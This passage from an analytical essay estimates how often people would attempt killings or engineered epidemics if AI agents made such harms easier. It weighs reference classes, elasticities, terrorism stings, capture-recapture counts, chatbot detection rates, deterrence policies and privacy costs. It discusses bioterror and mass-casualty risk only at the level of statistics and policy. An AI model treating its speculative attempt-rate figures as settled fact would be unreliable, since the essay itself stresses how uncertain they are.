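Science graduates' success in the laboratory rises elevenfold, so the same elasticities would multiply their attempts by a factor of 1 to 11. In this case, the elasticity adds as much uncertainty as either correction.

This method assumes that the errors are independent, but often they are not. Several of Righetti's reviewers pointed out that people who manage difficult laboratory work are probably unusually capable, and so more likely to manage the rest. The chance of success at each stage should therefore be estimated only for people who reached that stage.

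It also helps to compare the result with a forecast made in a different way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 62 per cent, or about 4 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly. The experts thought infrastructure errors and cyberattacks were more likely causes than people deliberately using AI as a weapon. A rate of 4 attempts per million biologists would mean a 3 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic from this group alone, which is most of the experts' yearly figure for all AI-caused events. Either the top of the range is too high or the experts are too optimistic.

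### How far each kind of evidence carries

Analysts can make their worst errors when choosing the reference class, because evidence about one kind of harm may not apply to another.

| Evidence | Good for estimating | Poor for estimating |
|---|---|---|
| Murder orders | Attempts to have a particular person killed | Attempts at mass killing |
| Terrorism stings | The most that suspects might do if someone helped them | The number of willing people in the population |
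| Changes in how easy a harm is | The elasticity for similar acts | The number of attempts to start from |
| Databases of plots | Attempts at the present level of difficulty | Attempts if the harm became easier |
| Chatbot records | Changes over time among one company's users | The number of users who intend an attack |

Someone estimating how many people would use an AI agent to arrange a killing could reasonably start between the fake hitman website's 0.08 serious orders per million adults a year and the 2 per million who hired an undercover investigator in Houston. But those figures are almost no help in estimating mass killing. The United States has roughly 4,000 homicides for every public mass shooting, but there is no reason to think the same ratio holds between murder orders and attempts to cause an epidemic, since their motives are so different. If it did, 0.08 would become 0.00002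 per million, which is 50 times lower than the best guess in Righetti's appendix.

Stings can suggest an upper estimate of how many people would do serious harm if it became easier, but only among the people whom informants approached. Fewer of them would probably have acted if they had been given only a weapon, without the money and encouragement.

Small attacks can also help to predict large ones. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) describes an algorithm related to the methods that seismologists and insurers use for rare disasters. Suppose 100 attacks a year kill at least ten people, and each tenfold rise in deaths makes attacks ten times rarer. An attack that kills at least 10,000 people would then happen about once in ten years. This method makes good use of a long record, but it assumes that large attacks have the same causes as small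 ones, and an engineered virus differs from a bomb in more than scale. The record also reflects how hard attacks were in the past.

### When the past is a poor guide

A past rate may not hold if the act changes. Ivins had to prepare the anthrax himself, whereas someone with a capable AI agent might only have to ask. Rates can also change without new technology. By one count Righetti cites, jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s. The Poisson limits assume a steady rate, so they are too narrow for violence that comes in waves. But the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons. An analyst can allow for such changes by multiplying the estimate by a factor of, say, a third to three, and by treating an attack that needs only a typed request as a separate harm with its own reference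 class.

Attackers also adapt to what defenders do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example with two possible attacks, A and B, perhaps on different cities. A has a 30 per cent chance of success and B has 60 per cent. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he will switch to A 40 per cent of the time. Splitting the defence budget between A and B then saves 576,000 lives on average, while spending it all on B, which seems best from the chances of success alone, saves 540,000.

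An AI model that could evaluate plans might give attackers this kind of knowledge. Brown and Cox argue that better information can reduce the threat, because an attacker who learns that neither plan would work has no reason to try. If the attacker in their example can check both plans, the chance of an attack falls from 100 to 72 per cent, but the chance of a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 per cent because every attack that goes ahead succeeds. An accurate AI adviser could likewise reduce the number of attempts while increasing the harm.

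The most extreme people may be missing from every dataset, especially if they are waiting for a method that doesn't exist yet. Comparing two incomplete lists can give some idea of how many are missing. Suppose police know of 40 people planning attacks, an AI company has flagged 30, and six are on both lists. The company has therefore found 15 per cent of the people known to police. If it has found the same share of all planners, there are about 200 in total, most of whom are on neither list. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It fails for people who can't appear on either list, such as a loner who tells nobody and uses a downloaded model. An analyst can only assume a number for such people and check whether it would change the decision.

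Any decision about how much to spend on safeguards implies an attempt rate, even if the people making it refuse to estimate one. But there is good reason to distrust a single figure for the yearly risk of an epidemic. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009), a study by scientists who advise the Pentagon, concluded that nobody can validate a model of events that have never happened, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". It also warned against building models instead of collecting data. JASON thought that smaller, well-defined parts of the problem could be tested, however. For example, an analyst could predict how far booter attacks will fall after the next police operation and compare the prediction with the count.

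Expert review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Righetti's reviewers were asked to spend about five hours on their estimates and could revise them after reading one another's reasons. Even so, some pairs of reviewers gave 90 per cent ranges that did not overlap, so at least one reviewer in each pair was probably too confident. Averaging their answers into one number would hide this disagreement. Murray and colleagues instead ran a separate simulation for each expert and pooled the results, which keeps the disagreement in the final range.

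### What would change for policy

Policymakers can reduce the help attackers get or make people less willing to try. Which works better depends on the elasticity. The table shows how far successful attacks would fall under three measures.

| Elasticity | Halve the chance of success in secret | Halve it and let attackers know | Double the cost that attackers expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
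| 0.3 | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 69% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 50% |

If the number of attempts is fixed, the danger comes from a few people who will try whatever happens, so deterrence does nothing and the priority is to keep useful help away from them. Righetti suggests blocking dangerous answers, removing dangerous material from training data and restricting who can use the most capable systems.

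If attempts rise steeply as harm gets easier, many of the new attackers will be less determined, so measures that put people off become much more valuable. These include identity checks, waiting periods and clear warnings that the company may contact the police. British adverts telling teenagers that booter attacks were illegal seem to have had this deterrent effect. Safeguards should also be visible, because people who don't know about them may still try. The main weakness of these measures is that a determined user can switch to a downloaded model without them.

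Detection also works better when more people are planning attacks. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a chatbot's billion users were planning attacks, and only one in 13 of the people referred to police was a real planner. With 10,000 planners and the same error rates, nearly half would be.

Some decisions are right across the whole range of estimates. For example, a safeguard that halved the risk from trained biologists would save between 65 and 40,000 lives a year, worth about $570 million to $350 billion at the US government value of $8.75 million per life. If it cost $100 million a year, it would be worth having even at the bottom of the range, so a better estimate of the attempt rate would not change the decision. If it cost $10 billion a year, it would be worth having in the middle of the range but not at the bottom, so better data could be very valuable.

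When the probabilities remain unclear, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. This rule makes sense for dividing a fixed budget between two cities, but it is a poor guide to how large the budget should be, because the worst case of an engineered epidemic could justify almost any expense.

### The data worth collecting, and its privacy cost

AI companies hold the most useful missing data. A company could publish a count for every stage of its review, along with its total number of users. It could also compare these numbers before and after releasing a more capable model or adding a visible safeguard, which would help measure the elasticity.

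Police and prosecutors hold records of abandoned plots, tips that led nowhere and people who refused an informant's offer. These records are scattered, and Righetti quotes an official US document saying that local forces do not have to report ideologically motivated crimes they have dealt with themselves. A confidential audit could quickly settle some disputes, such as whether the public record misses most of the people who intend to use ricin. If there were ten such people a year in the United States and police knew of half of them, an audit of one year's files would have only a 4 per cent chance of finding fewer than two.

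Companies that make DNA to order also know who has tried to buy dangerous sequences. Their practices differ, and some reject a suspicious order without telling the police, so nobody has a complete count of these attempts. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence on intent than any of these sources. JASON recommended that US agencies share data with one another and with academics.

All of this would reduce privacy. To find out whether people banned from a chatbot later commit violence, someone has to link private conversations to criminal records, and most of the people involved will have done nothing wrong. Identity checks would take anonymity away from everyone who asks a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner. An independent body could reduce the first problem by linking the records itself and publishing only totals.

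Measuring a rate also requires much less intrusion than catching every attacker. In the chatbot example, the detector flagged about a million people, 900 of whom were planning an attack. Reviewers who read a random 1 per cent of the flagged cases would look at about 10,000 people and find around nine planners. The 95 per cent limits for a count of nine are about 4 and 17, so the estimate for all flagged users would be between 400 and 1,700. That is precise enough to detect a tenfold rise, and it leaves 99 per cent of the flagged conversations unread. But the reviewers would have to distinguish people planning an attack from people writing fiction about one, and no company has shown how often its reviewers get this right.
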